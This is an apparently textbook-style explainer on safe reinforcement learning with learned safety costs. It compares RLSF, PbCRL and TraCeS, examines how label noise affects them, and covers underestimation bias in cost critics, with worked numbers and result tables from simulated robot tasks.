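A designer who knew how much the cost model overestimated could raise the budget by that amount and keep the guarantee, but nobody knows the amount in advance, and it changes with the policy. Chirra and colleagues added a constant to the budget on Car Circle, a task in which a simulated car drives in circles between two boundaries. Larger additions gave better results, but the guarantee fails once the addition exceeds the overestimate.

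### How RLSF performed with coarse and fine labels

Whole-run labels were enough for some tasks. On Walker2d, where a two-legged robot must run without exceeding a speed limit, RLSF used about 4,200 labels, one for each 1,000-step run. The trained robot broke the limit on 0.05% of steps and earned a return (total reward) of 2,783, while the best run of PPO-Lagrangian with true costs earned 2,947.

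For the tasks with obstacles, Chirra and colleagues labelled every step, because the robots touched obstacles so briefly that a label on a longer segment wouldn't show which steps were unsafe. On Point Goal, which is similar to the running example, RLSF had a return of 24.65 at a cost of 35.08, under a budget of 40. The best run with true costs had a return of 26.16 and a cost of 34.19. But RLSF needed labels for about 7,900 runs of 1,000 steps each, or nearly 8 million labels, so they would have to come from a script rather than a team of reviewers.

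A cost function learned with one robot can sometimes be used to train another. Chirra and colleagues used the costs learned on Point Goal to train a robot with a more complex body on the same task, without new labels. This robot had a cost of 37.3 and a return of 1.20, compared with 40.9 and 1.45 when trained with the true costs. The result gives some support to the conjecture by Ray and colleagues that safety rules transfer well, although their conjecture was about transfer between tasks.

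### Comparing runs in pairs

A reviewer can also watch two runs and say which was safer. The Bradley–Terry model turns these comparisons into scores. If runs $A$ and $B$ have estimated costs $\hat C_A$ and $\hat C_B$, the model predicts that the reviewer will call $A$ safer with probability

$$\sigma(\hat C_B-\hat C_A),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}} .$$

A difference of 2 gives a probability of 88%. Training minimizes the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the reviewer's answer. A run's score is the sum of its steps' scores, so the trained model can supply a cost for each step.

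Adding 100 to every score would leave all these probabilities unchanged, so comparisons alone can't tell the learner which runs are acceptable. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* therefore also uses a safe or unsafe label for each run. It treats the label as a comparison with an imaginary run that is exactly at the limit and has a score of zero, so the predicted probability that a run is safe is $\sigma(-\hat C)$. With $\epsilon=1$ for a run labelled safe and 0 for an unsafe one, the loss for this part is

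$$L_{\text{safe}}=-\big[\epsilon\log\sigma(-\hat C)+(1-\epsilon)\log\sigma(\hat C)\big].$$

The policy then has to keep its average score at or below zero, which takes the place of a budget.

The trouble is that a model can rank every run correctly and still get the average wrong. Suppose the acceptable limit is 20 contacts and the robot completes ten runs:

| Number of runs | Real contacts | Contacts above or below the limit | Learned score |
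|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10 | −10 | −1 |
| 3 | 30 | +10 | +1 |
| 1 | 110 | +90 | +2 |
| Average of all ten | 26 | +6 | −0.1 |

The learned scores rank all the runs correctly and have the right signs. But the real average is 6 contacts over the limit, while the average score is just under it, so the multiplier falls when it should rise.

The worst run's score is too low because the labels contain almost no information about how large it should be. A reviewer who always picks the run with fewer contacts gives the same answer for 30 against 110 as for 30 against 31. The loss also flattens out, so training barely raises an unsafe run's score past 5, where the model predicts its label with 99% confidence. If reviewers made more mistakes on close pairs, those mistakes would give some information about the size of the gaps, but the paper's method assumes error-free judgements.

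Safety costs are especially vulnerable to this because they tend to have a heavy tail, with a few runs having very high costs. A robot that hits one obstacle is often in a position to hit more. In the paper's sample of 5,000 runs on a Goal task, the true costs had a long tail and an average above the limit, while the Bradley–Terry estimates were roughly symmetric and had an average below the limit.

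### Pushing unsafe runs higher

The paper's method, PbCRL, replaces $\log\sigma(\hat C)$ with $\log\sigma(\hat C-\delta)$ in the loss for unsafe runs. With $\delta=1$, an unsafe run needs a score of 2 to reach the confidence that a score of 1 gave before, so training keeps raising its score for longer. The paper calls the interval between 0 and $\delta$ a dead zone.

If this raised each of the four unsafe runs in the table by one point, the average score would go from −0.1 to +0.3, and the learner would correctly treat the policy as over the limit. But the dead zone adds about as much to a moderately bad run as to a disastrous one. Suppose the worst run had 30 contacts instead of 110. The real average would be 18, which is acceptable. But if the four unsafe runs all had a score of 2, the average score would be +0.2, and the learner would reject the policy. The right $\delta$ therefore depends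 on how severe the unsafe runs are.

The paper proves that the dead zone gives every unsafe run a higher score than the original loss would after the same number of training steps, which makes the upper tail heavier. The proof assumes that training can adjust each run's score freely, and it leaves out the comparisons between runs. It shows that the estimates move up, but not how far they should move.

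While the policy is training, PbCRL adjusts $\delta$ to reduce the difference between the share of recent runs that the model predicts are unsafe and the share that reviewers labelled unsafe. This comparison measures how often runs are unsafe but not how bad they are. Four out of ten runs are unsafe in both versions of the example, so the comparison could not distinguish the two versions.

PbCRL also adds a loss term that encourages scores to vary between runs, since the policy learns little from a cost model that gives every run nearly the same score. On Goal, removing this term barely changed the final cost but lowered the final return from 23.4 to 20.7. Halfway through training, the cost was 24.8 without the term and 18.4 with it, compared with a budget of 20.

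### True costs after training on learned costs

The paper compares policies trained on Safety Gymnasium tasks with PbCRL, plain Bradley–Terry scores, RLSF and the true costs. All the judgements came from the simulator, and each method that learned from them was limited to 20,000 queries. The table gives the average true cost over five training runs, with the return in parentheses.

| Cost used in training | Goal (budget 20) | Push (budget 35) | Button (budget 40) |
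|---|---|---|---|
| True cost | 20.70 (23.50) | 36.17 (4.77) | 38.25 (8.96) |
| Plain Bradley–Terry | 26.97 (24.26) | 41.85 (4.09) | 50.78 (9.01) |
| PbCRL | 18.50 (23.41) | 34.86 (3.20) | 37.51 (8.73) |
| RLSF | 8.20 (5.78) | 20.05 (1.07) | 4.26 (−2.01) |

Plain Bradley–Terry exceeded the budget on all three tasks, by 35% on Goal and 27% on Button. Someone watching the training log would not have noticed the excess. On Button, for example, the average learned cost was −0.51, just under the limit of zero. The excess was smaller on three tasks with speed limits, and on Walker2d there was none.

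Checking the cost model's accuracy would not have helped either. On Button, plain Bradley–Terry correctly classified 82% of runs as safe or unsafe and PbCRL 80%, a difference within the margin of error. Yet the policy trained with Bradley–Terry had 13 more units of true cost per run. Classification accuracy measures whether each score is on the right side of zero, but the constraint depends on the average score.

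RLSF failed in the opposite direction, by overestimating the cost. On Goal, its learned cost was 89.52 when the true cost was 8.20, so the estimate stayed far above the budget of 20 while the robot gave up most of its reward. The paper attributes this to labels that covered whole runs. Chirra and colleagues labelled single steps on their version of this task and saw no such collapse, but when they tested longer segments, performance on Point Goal also fell sharply. The poor result is therefore evidence about coarse labels on obstacle tasks, and RLSF might have done much better with step labels.

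To test the dead zone separately, the paper varied $\delta$ during the cost model's initial training:

| $\delta$ | Goal cost (budget 20) | Goal return | Push cost (budget 35) | Push return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28.05 | 24.55 | 42.50 | 4.15 |
| 0.1 | 27.46 | 24.79 | 40.26 | 3.81 |
| 1 | 18.50 | 23.41 | 34.86 | 3.20 |
| 2 | 16.49 | 22.51 | 30.91 | 2.96 |

With $\delta = 1$, the cost fell just under budget on both tasks, and the distribution of learned costs was closest to the true distribution. With $\delta = 2$, the policies were safer than they needed to be and earned less reward. A designer with only human judgements could not produce this table, because identifying the best $\delta$ requires the true costs.

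PbCRL also had an advantage that designers may lack, an agent already trained with the true costs. Before policy training, it used 18,000 of its 20,000 queries on that agent's runs. The other 2,000 covered the new policy's own runs, and without them the policy's cost on Goal was 22.70, which was over budget.

### Learning when a run goes too far

In *TraCeS*, Low, Gong and Kumar (2026) use a reviewer's answers to whether the robot has gone too far yet, a question that can be asked at any point in a run. They assume that the answer can change from no to yes but never back, so if a run is acceptable up to step 20 and unacceptable by step 40, the violation happened in between. The learner receives only these answers, not the cost function or the budget.

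The cost model is a recurrent network, which reads the run one step at a time and carries forward a summary of what has happened. It gives each step a credit $P_t$ between 0 and 1, and the product of the credits is the predicted probability that the robot has not yet violated the limit:

$$\hat P(\text{no violation by step }T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}P_t .$$

For example, credits of 0.99, 0.98, 0.30 and 0.95 multiply to 0.28, and the third step is responsible for most of the drop. Training compares this product with the reviewer's answer through the usual classification loss,

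$$L=-\big[\psi\log\hat P+(1-\psi)\log(1-\hat P)\big],$$

where $\psi$ is 1 if the run was still acceptable. Products like this made Chirra and colleagues' original loss unstable on long segments. Low and colleagues fit the product directly, but they put a lower limit on each credit and, in their main experiments, used labels from several points in each run.

The summary of earlier steps lets TraCeS represent a limit on total cost. RLSF always gives the same action in the same state the same cost, whereas a TraCeS credit can depend on what came before. The first contact in a run might hardly change the probability, and the 26th might cut it to nearly zero. In the experiments, the learned costs tended to peak near the step where the true total passed the limit. The policy and the cost critic also receive the summary, because a step that is harmless early in a run can break the limit later.

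To train a policy, the designer chooses the share $q$ of runs that must be acceptable, and Low and colleagues use 0.9. PPO-Lagrangian needs costs that add up over a run, so they take logarithms and apply Jensen's inequality:

$$\log\mathbb{E}\Big[\prod_t P_t\Big]\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\log P_t\Big].$$

If the right-hand side is at least $\log q$, the left-hand side is too. Each step can therefore have a cost of $-\log P_t$, with a budget of $-\log q$, which is about 0.105 for $q=0.9$.

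The substitution makes the constraint stricter, sometimes by a lot. Suppose nine runs have a predicted probability of 0.99 and the tenth has 0.1. The average is 0.901, which meets the target of 0.9, but the average cost in logarithms is 0.24, more than twice the budget. If every bad run had a probability of 0.1 and every good one had a probability of 1, the constraint would allow only one bad run in 22. The stricter constraint still offers no protection if the model assigns a dangerous run a high probability of being acceptable.

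Because TraCeS limits the share of unacceptable runs, it doesn't need to estimate the average of a heavy-tailed cost. But a run with 26 contacts counts the same as one with 250 if both are clearly over the limit, so the constraint alone doesn't control how bad the worst runs are.

### What TraCeS achieved and how many labels it needed

Low and colleagues tested TraCeS on 12 simulated tasks with a hidden cost budget of 25, using eight training runs per task. Its average true cost was under 25 on every task, while PPO-Lagrangian, which was given the true costs and budget, exceeded 25 on five. Extra caution probably explains part of this difference, since TraCeS also earned less reward than PPO-Lagrangian on 11 of the 12 tasks. On Walker2d, for example, TraCeS earned 2,211 and PPO-Lagrangian earned 2,682.

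With a simpler model that learned a cost for each step and a separate budget, the agent exceeded the cost limit on seven tasks. Low and colleagues point out that adding the same constant to this model's total cost and its budget leaves every prediction unchanged, so the labels don't determine either number.

TraCeS had mixed results against RLSF. On Walker2d and HalfCheetah, which both have a speed limit, RLSF earned more reward than TraCeS and had almost no cost, although it knew the budget and used more labelled runs. On one Car Circle task, RLSF averaged a cost of 33.8. This doesn't contradict its proof, which requires any contact to make a segment unsafe. The labels in this experiment recorded whether the run's total cost had passed 25, so a segment with several contacts could still count as safe.

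In the main experiments, TraCeS received a label every 20 steps, or every five on the shortest tasks. A 1,000-step run had 50 labels. A reviewer could supply all 50 with one judgement, by marking the first checkpoint at which the run had become unsafe.

The results were less reliable with 5,000 labelled runs and only one label at the end of each. The average cost was still well below 25 on two of the four tasks, at 16.6 and 6.2. It was 26.6 on another and 50.8 on HalfCheetah, with large differences between training runs.

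Nearly all of these labels came from simulators, but Low and colleagues also ran a small test with a person. The annotator watched the HalfCheetah robot and marked whether it fell within 150 steps. Each method trained three times on 100 labelled runs, and the annotator then judged ten new runs from each trained policy. The robot stayed up in 67% of runs with TraCeS, 50% with RLSF and 33% with the simpler model, but 30 test runs per method are too few to be confident about the ranking.

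### Inferring constraints from demonstrations

Designers who have recordings of skilled operators may not need labels. If operators keep driving the long way around a patch of floor when crossing it would save time, the patch is probably off limits. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning infers constraints in this way. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2022) explains that these methods generally assume the reward is known, because many combinations of rewards and constraints could explain the same behaviour. For example, operators might avoid the patch only because crossing it gains them nothing.

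The most common approach assumes that a demonstrator chooses an allowed run with probability proportional to $e^{r}$, where $r$ is the run's total reward, and never chooses a forbidden one. Suppose a demonstrator chooses between a shortcut with a reward of 5 and a long route with a reward of 3, and takes the long route in all ten demonstrations. If both routes were allowed, the demonstrator would take the long route about 12% of the time, and the chance of taking it all ten times would be less than one in a billion. If the shortcut is forbidden, that chance is 1, so the method classifies the shortcut as forbidden.

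The methods look for the smallest set of constraints that explains the data, because otherwise they could fit the recordings even better by forbidding everything the demonstrators didn't do. For tasks with continuous movements, they replace "allowed" and "forbidden" with a feasibility score between 0 and 1. Training raises the score of the steps the demonstrators took and lowers the score of the steps the current policy takes. The program then retrains the policy under the new constraint and repeats both updates until the policy behaves like the demonstrators.

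This goes wrong when the demonstrators break the rules. In the strict version, a forbidden run has zero probability, so a single demonstration of the shortcut rules out the correct constraint, even if a thousand others take the long route. The graded version is less brittle, but it reproduces the violations because its updates cancel out when the policy takes each step as often as the demonstrators did. If one demonstration in ten uses the shortcut, the fitted model gives the shortcut a feasibility of about 0.015, and a policy that follows the model also takes it in one run in ten.

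Liu and colleagues built their benchmark partly to study this problem. Because nobody knows the exact constraints that human drivers follow, they added their own constraints to simulated robot and highway-driving tasks and trained expert agents to obey them. The program marks every expert run that violates the known constraint, and researchers can choose whether to include the marked runs among the demonstrations. Outside a simulator, someone would have to recognize violations to remove the bad runs, which is the labelling work that demonstrations were supposed to avoid.

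A budget also makes the cost function harder to learn, because an operator who stays within 25 contacts per run still drives through hazards. A method that classifies each place as allowed or forbidden would use these recordings to classify the hazards as allowed.

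## Testing how much label noise a method tolerates

Nearly all the results so far came from simulators that labelled every run correctly. Researchers can test how well a method tolerates wrong labels by flipping some of the labels on purpose, training an agent on the result, and measuring its violations with the simulator's true costs. Tests of TraCeS and PbCRL both used faulty labels, but only the TraCeS test reports the true costs of the trained agents.

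### TraCeS with flipped labels

TraCeS learns from labels given at checkpoints during a run. Each label records whether the total cost has passed a hidden limit. Low and colleagues flipped each label with a fixed probability, when they first trained the cost model and when they updated it during policy training.

Low and colleagues trained eight agents per setting, each with a different random seed, and measured each agent's true cost over 100 test runs. Each agent had labels for 1,000 runs, and the hidden limit was a cost of 25. The table gives averages over the eight seeds, with standard deviations in parentheses. Ant and Hopper are legged robots with a speed limit, while the robots in AntRun and CarRun must run between two boundaries.

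| Labels flipped | Measure | Ant | Hopper | AntRun | CarRun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Cost | 16.3 (4.7) | 18.0 (4.7) | 23.0 (4.0) | 21.4 (4.8) |
| None | Reward | 2,522 (150) | 1,426 (123) | 494 (63) | 566 (6) |
| 5% | Cost | 15.9 (7.8) | 33.9 (20.6) | 21.0 (4.0) | 17.8 (3.1) |
| 5% | Reward | 2,607 (218) | 1,344 (90) | 469 (43) | 544 (40) |
| 10% | Cost | 24.4 (14.1) | 27.3 (29.2) | 18.8 (8.4) | 11.7 (6.7) |
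| 10% | Reward | 2,293 (434) | 1,373 (119) | 364 (105) | 532 (46) |
| 20% | Cost | 17.2 (18.9) | 49.0 (55.2) | 25.8 (15.0) | 27.4 (35.7) |
| 20% | Reward | 2,346 (375) | 1,310 (155) | 310 (90) | 457 (149) |

Low and colleagues conclude that cost stays near or below the limit with up to 10% of labels flipped, and close to it at 20%. That is a fair summary of the average costs on three of the tasks, although reward on AntRun fell by 37%. On Hopper, however, the average cost was 36% over the limit with 5% of labels flipped and almost double the limit with 20%.

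But results on Hopper are erratic even without label errors. PPO-Lagrangian, trained on the true costs, averaged 29.1 with a standard deviation of 36.2. TraCeS averaged 31.1 when given correct labels for 1,000 randomly chosen runs instead of the runs it would normally select. The average of 49.0 has a standard error of about 20, so it is only a little over one standard error above the limit. Eight seeds are too few to show how much of Hopper's overshoot came from the flipped labels, and the results don't support the claim that its cost stays close to the limit.

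Flipping labels had a clearer effect on the spread between seeds. When the share of flipped labels rose from 0 to 20%, the standard deviation of cost grew by a factor of about 4 on Ant and AntRun, 7 on CarRun and 12 on Hopper. Ant's average cost hardly changed, but its standard deviation rose to 18.9. If all eight Ant agents had costs between 0 and the limit of 25, with an average of 17.2, the standard deviation could be at most about 12, so at least one agent must have been over the limit. At 20% flips, the other three tasks had average costs above 25, so every task had at least one agent over the limit.

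### Why flipped labels can make an agent cautious

Low and colleagues argue that noisy labels make TraCeS more conservative. TraCeS aims for at least 90% of runs to be acceptable, but it trains on a stricter constraint that uses the logarithm of each run's predicted probability $\hat p$ of being acceptable. They prove that the gap between the two versions satisfies

$$\log\mathbb{E}[\hat p]-\mathbb{E}[\log\hat p]\ \le\ \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat p)}{2\epsilon^2},$$

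where $\epsilon$ is the lowest value that $\hat p$ can take. In their account, noise makes the predictions vary more, which widens the gap and tightens the constraint. But the theorem gives only an upper limit on the gap, and they don't report how much the predictions varied.

A simpler reason to expect caution is that label noise lowers the predicted probability that an acceptable run is acceptable. Suppose the cost model learns the exact probability of each noisy label. With 20% of labels flipped, it predicts 0.8 for an acceptable run and 0.2 for an unacceptable one, so no policy can reach an average of 0.9, even if it never breaks the limit. False alarms caused the same problem for a direct count of contacts, and it arises at any flip rate above 10%. At exactly 10%, the constraint allows no unacceptable runs, and at 5% it allows about 5.6%. In the 20% example, the predictions also vary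 less than they would with correct labels, because they lie between 0.2 and 0.8 instead of between 0 and 1.

The real cost model probably did not fit the noisy labels this closely, since Ant kept 93% of its reward with 20% of labels flipped. Still, with up to 10% flipped, both cost and reward fell on AntRun and CarRun, which looks like caution. At 20%, reward fell further but cost rose above the limit. Trying harder to reduce the learned cost makes the robot safer only if the learned cost still tracks the true one. The theorem doesn't show whether it does, because it compares two calculations that use the same predictions, right or wrong.

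### The test with human labels

Low and colleagues also cite their small human study as evidence that TraCeS tolerates noisy feedback. In that study, TraCeS kept the robot upright more often than RLSF or the simpler cost-and-threshold model did. The annotator did not know which method had produced each run, which guards against bias in the comparison.

Nobody measured how often the annotator was wrong. A fall is easy to see, so the labels may have been nearly perfect. With ten test runs per seed, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points between seeds. The reported standard deviations were 17.0 for TraCeS, 8.2 for RLSF and 26.2 for the simpler model.

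The study also removed the task reward, so the robot was trained only to stay upright. Training therefore did not push it towards unsafe behaviour that earned more reward and that the labels missed.

### PbCRL with noisy preferences

PbCRL learns costs from comparisons between runs and uses a dead zone to push the scores of unsafe runs higher. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* tests how closely these learned costs match the true ones when up to 30% of the preference labels are wrong. The paper doesn't report the cost or reward of agents trained on the noisy labels.

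The measure is the 2-Wasserstein distance between the distributions of learned and true costs. For two sets of $n$ costs, it can be calculated by sorting both sets, pairing the lowest with the lowest and so on up to the highest, and taking the root mean square of the differences:

$$W_2=\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(C_{(i)}-\hat C_{(i)}\big)^2},$$

where $C_{(i)}$ and $\hat C_{(i)}$ are the $i$-th smallest true and learned costs. The paper compares PbCRL with plain Bradley–Terry scores on the Goal task and on a driving task in which a car has to get past a blocked road.

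| Wrong labels | Goal, PbCRL | Goal, Bradley–Terry | Driving, PbCRL | Driving, Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.8 | 42.7 | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| 5% | 24.5 | 53.4 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| 10% | 36.8 | 60.1 | 7.3 | 7.2 |
| 30% | 82.8 | 79.6 | 9.4 | 10.2 |

On Goal, PbCRL's large advantage disappears between 10% and 30% label noise. One possible reason is the dead zone. If the safe and unsafe labels were wrong as often as the comparisons, the dead zone would also have raised the scores of safe runs mislabelled as unsafe. The paper mentions only "preference label noise", so it isn't clear whether the safe and unsafe labels were affected.

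On the driving task, PbCRL's distance grew by about 60%, compared with almost fivefold on Goal. The paper attributes the difference to the clear boundaries on a highway, such as lane lines and minimum distances between vehicles, which limit how wrong the learned costs can be. The two methods were about equally close to the true costs at every noise level on this task, so the driving results give little reason to prefer either.

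### Why the distance doesn't show whether an agent is safe

Suppose three runs have true costs of 10, 20 and 30, and the budget is 22. One cost model estimates them as 15, 25 and 35, and another as 5, 15 and 25. Both have a distance of 5 from the true costs. The first model makes an acceptable policy look over budget, while the second would let the true average rise to 27 before the estimate reached the budget. A third model estimates them as 30, 20 and 10. Its distance is zero because the sorted costs match, but training on it would push the robot towards the most dangerous run.

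The average estimate can differ from the true average by at most the distance $W_2$. This bound is not very useful on Goal, where $W_2$ is 16.8 even with perfect labels and the budget is 20.

The paper's results with perfect labels include similar cases. On the driving task, PbCRL and Bradley–Terry had distances of 5.9 and 6.0, but only the agent trained with PbCRL stayed within budget. On Goal, Bradley–Terry had a smaller distance than RLSF's 68.1, but its agent exceeded the budget while RLSF's stayed far under it.

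Moderate noise might matter on Goal. With 10% of labels wrong, PbCRL's distance is 36.8. This is about the same as its distance with correct labels and little or no dead zone, and agents trained in that second setting exceeded the budget by around 40%. But the noise might have pushed the learned costs in the opposite direction, which would make the agent too cautious instead. Checking this would require training agents on the noisy labels and measuring their true costs.

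### Random noise in a numerical cost

Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested noise in a numerical cost, rather than flipped labels, in *Robust Gymnasium*. This benchmark has over 60 tasks and lets researchers disturb the agent's observations, its actions or the environment. The disturbances listed for its safety tasks cover state, action and reward but not cost, although one of the experiments does disturb the cost.

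In that experiment, they trained a simulated walking robot, Walker2d, and added Gaussian noise to the safety cost it observed at each step. The noise had a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.15 or 0.3. They compared two algorithms that don't use a Lagrange multiplier. CRPO improves reward when the estimated cost is within the limit and reduces cost when it isn't. PCRPO also adjusts the reward and cost updates when they conflict.

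CRPO's performance fell quickly once Gu and colleagues added the noise, but PCRPO performed better with noise than without it. They suggest that a suitable amount of disturbance during training may improve performance, but they generally used only three seeds for single-agent tests, so the improvement could be due to chance. When they disturbed the robot's observations instead of its cost, both algorithms earned less reward.

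Zero-mean noise leaves the expected total cost unchanged. Even at the higher noise level, it would add a standard deviation of only about 9.5 to the total cost of a 1,000-step run and about 1.7 to the average of 30 runs. CRPO may have performed poorly because it chooses its update based on whether the estimated cost is above or below the limit, so when the estimate is near the limit, noise can switch it back and forth. PCRPO's result is encouraging for noisy meters but gives no evidence about sensors that miss contacts.

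### How to run a better test

A designer choosing a method needs to know how often agents trained on faulty labels will break the real limit, and how much reward they will lose. The three published tests provide different parts of the evidence needed.

| Feature of the test | TraCeS | PbCRL | Gu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate sweeps of misses and false alarms | No | No | No |
| Errors tied to particular states | No | No | No |
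| Errors in both initial training and later updates | Yes | Not stated | Throughout training; no separate cost model |
| Trained agents scored on clean true cost | Yes | No | Not stated; noise continues during testing |
| Share of seeds over budget | No | No | No |
| Comparison with another method under the same noise | No | Yes | Yes |

Misses and false alarms need separate sweeps because they push the agent in opposite directions. If 90% of the true labels are acceptable, as they might be late in training, and the tester flips 20% of all labels, false alarms will outnumber misses nine to one, so the test will mostly measure the effect of false alarms. With a 20% miss rate and no false alarms, a TraCeS cost model that fitted the labels perfectly would give unacceptable runs a 0.2 probability of being acceptable, and the constraint would allow 6.5% of runs to be unacceptable. If correct labels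 lowered that probability to 0.01, the constraint would allow only 2.3%. A test that flips labels in both directions could easily hide how much misses loosen the constraint.

The range of error rates to test depends on what the labels cover. For the robot with a budget of 25 contacts in 1,000 steps, a tester could try miss rates of 10%, 20% and 40% with no false alarms. The false-alarm sweep should use much lower rates, such as 0.5%, 1% and 2%, because above 2.5% the false alarms alone would, on average, push a direct count over budget. A few combinations of misses and false alarms would then show whether they cancel as expected.

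To test errors tied to particular states, the tester can keep the overall miss rate the same and change only where the misses happen. For example, if an early version of the robot makes equal numbers of contacts at ten hazards, hiding every contact at one hazard gives a miss rate of 10%. One group of agents can train with those contacts hidden, and a second group with a random 10% of all contacts hidden. The hazard chosen for the first group should lie on a useful shortcut, because otherwise the robot has little reason to go there. If training moves contacts to that hazard, the first group will have a higher true cost than the second, even though both started with the same miss rate.

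Label errors should also resemble the mistakes a real reviewer or sensor makes. In the TraCeS test, a 1,000-step run on Ant or Hopper had 50 checkpoint labels, and the test flipped each one independently. At a 20% flip rate, about ten of the labels would be wrong, and a run could appear to become unacceptable and then acceptable again, which is impossible with correct labels. A reviewer who overlooks a violation is more likely to get every later checkpoint wrong too, so the other labels for that run would be much less useful for correcting the mistake.

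Wrong labels should stay wrong when the program reuses old data. If it picks new labels to flip each time it retrains the cost model, the errors will partly average out, which wouldn't happen with stored human judgements. Labels collected after the initial training should also include errors. PbCRL, for example, gets most of its labels before policy training, so if only those had errors, the correct labels collected later might partly offset them.

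The tester should use true costs only to score the finished agents. Using them to choose training settings or to pick the best version of an agent gives the method information it wouldn't have outside a simulator. Recording each finished agent's estimated cost is also useful, because the difference between the estimated and true costs is an error that wouldn't appear in the training log.

Finally, the results should include the share of seeds over budget and the reward, as well as the average cost. Hopper's average cost of 49.0, with a standard deviation of 55.2, could come from six agents at about 19 and two at about 139, which would put two of the eight over the limit. It could also come from seven agents at about 30 and one at about 186, which would put all eight over. Reward matters because an agent that never moves could pass the cost test.

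Eight seeds are enough to reveal common failures but not rare ones. If one agent in ten ends up over budget, there is a 43% chance that eight seeds will all look safe, but only a 4% chance that 30 will. However, a PbCRL run takes about five hours on its developers' hardware, so testing 30 seeds in each of ten conditions would take 1,500 hours, or about two months on one machine. A faster plan is to test every condition with eight seeds and then use 30 for the error rates closest to those of the real sensor or reviewer.

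## Keeping long-run cost estimates from falling too low

A learner can underestimate the cost of its own behaviour even if every label is correct. Each label gives the cost of a single step, but the learner also needs the total cost that will follow each action, which the cost critic estimates. These estimates always contain some error, and a learner that chooses actions with low estimated costs tends to choose ones the critic has underestimated. If the critic's estimate is 20% too low and the learner compares it with a budget of 25 contacts, the robot can make 31 contacts per run, as it would with a sensor that missed 20% of them.

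### How choosing the lowest estimate creates a bias

Suppose the robot can pass a hazard on the left or on the right, and both actions have a true future cost of 10. The critic estimates each cost as either 8 or 12, with equal chance and independently, so each estimate is correct on average. A robot that picks the lower estimate will find at least one 8 in three cases out of four. The expected estimate for its chosen action is therefore

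$$\tfrac34\times 8+\tfrac14\times 12=9 ,$$

although the true cost is 10 whichever way it goes. With five such actions to choose from, the expected estimate falls to about 8.1. The best of several finished policies looked too safe for the same reason, but here the selection happens throughout training.

A constrained learner also considers reward, so the size of the bias depends on the multiplier. Suppose passing on the left earns a reward of 5 and passing on the right earns 3. With a multiplier of 0.4, the cost estimates can shift the comparison by at most 1.6, which is less than the reward difference of 2, so the robot always goes left and its average estimate is correct. With a multiplier of 1, the robot goes right whenever the estimated cost is 12 on the left and 8 on the right, and the average estimate for its chosen action falls to 9. The bias can therefore grow as the learner puts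 more weight on safety.

When a robot has continuous controls rather than a short list of actions, training adjusts the action in whichever direction lowers the critic's cost estimate, and some of those directions lead to actions whose cost the critic has underestimated.

### How the error spreads to earlier states

Most critics learn by bootstrapping, which means that they use their own estimate for the next state as part of the training target for the current one:

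$$y=c(s,a)+\gamma\,\hat Q_c(s',a') .$$

Here $\hat Q_c$ is the critic's estimate, $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ is the action the policy would take there. If the estimate for $s'$ is 1 too low, the target for $s$ is too low by $\gamma$, even though the recorded step cost $c(s,a)$ is exact. If the robot also has two equally costly actions in $s$, choosing between them lowers the estimate by another 1. With $\gamma=0.99$, five such choices in a row make the estimate for the first state about 4.9 too low. A longer sequence could in principle bring the error close to $1/(1-\gamma)=100$, although few tasks would have that many such choices.

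Reusing old data makes the initial errors larger, because an off-policy learner must estimate the long-run cost of its current policy's actions, and the old data may contain few of those actions. If the errors in the example were 4 in either direction instead of 2, the expected minimum would be 8 instead of 9.

New data can correct this kind of error, but only after the robot has made the contacts that the critic failed to predict. By then the policy may have shifted to another action whose cost the critic underestimates.

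Wu and colleagues measured the bias of the cost estimates in SAC-Lagrangian, which adds a multiplier to the off-policy algorithm soft actor-critic. They ran the current policy for 100 episodes, averaged the discounted costs, and compared the result with the critic's estimate. On both example tasks, the critic severely underestimated the cost and the policy satisfied the constraint poorly.

The problem also affects methods that train on fresh data. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* made the same comparison, with 1,000 episodes per measurement, for PID Lagrangian and for Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which limits how far the policy can change in one update. The critics of both methods consistently underestimated cost across several tasks. The measurements do not show how much of this underestimation came from selection.

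### Adding a margin where critics disagree

Wu and colleagues' remedy is called Conservative Augmented Lagrangian, or CAL. It trains several cost critics, an ensemble, on the same data. The critics differ only in their random starting weights, so they tend to agree about actions that are common in the data and to disagree about rare ones. CAL replaces the single estimate with the ensemble's average plus $k$ standard deviations:

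$$\hat Q_c^{\text{UCB}}=\text{mean}_i\big(\hat Q_c^{\,i}\big)+k\cdot\text{std}_i\big(\hat Q_c^{\,i}\big).$$

The upper confidence bound (UCB) is the mean of the critics' estimates plus $k$ standard deviations. Suppose three critics estimate a policy's total cost as 18, 22 and 26. The mean is 22 and the standard deviation is about 3.27. With $k=0.5$ the UCB is 23.6, which is under a budget of 25, so the multiplier falls. With $k=2$ it is 28.5, which is over the budget, so the multiplier rises.

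The margin can also change which action has the lowest estimated cost. Suppose the critics estimate the cost of a familiar route as 21, 22 and 23, and the cost of an unfamiliar one as 15, 21 and 27. The unfamiliar route has the lower average, but with $k=2$ its estimate rises to 30.8, while the familiar route's rises only to 23.6. An action can no longer look safe merely because one or two critics have underestimated its cost.

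The drawback is that the learner rejects some policies that are within budget. In Wu and colleagues' tests, a larger $k$ generally lowered the cost, but too large a value also reduced reward. With $k=0$, violations were much more frequent, and on two of the button-pressing tasks the policy never settled within the limit. They used $k=0.5$ for every task except one, which used 0.8.

### Steadying the multiplier so that the margin can shrink

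CAL's other component is an augmented Lagrangian, which adds a penalty for the squared distance from the budget. Its effect on the policy update is to replace the multiplier $\lambda$ with

$$\tilde\lambda=\max\big\{0,\;\lambda+\rho\,(\hat C^{\text{UCB}}-d)\big\},$$

where $\hat C^{\text{UCB}}$ is the average of the raised estimates and $\rho$ controls the strength of the correction. Suppose $\lambda=0.5$, $\rho=0.1$ and the budget is 25. An estimate of 28 immediately raises the weight on cost to 0.8, whereas the ordinary update with a step size of 0.02 would raise it only to 0.56. An estimate of 23 lowers the weight to 0.3, and an estimate of 20 lowers it to zero, so the learner stops reducing cost when it has plenty of budget left.

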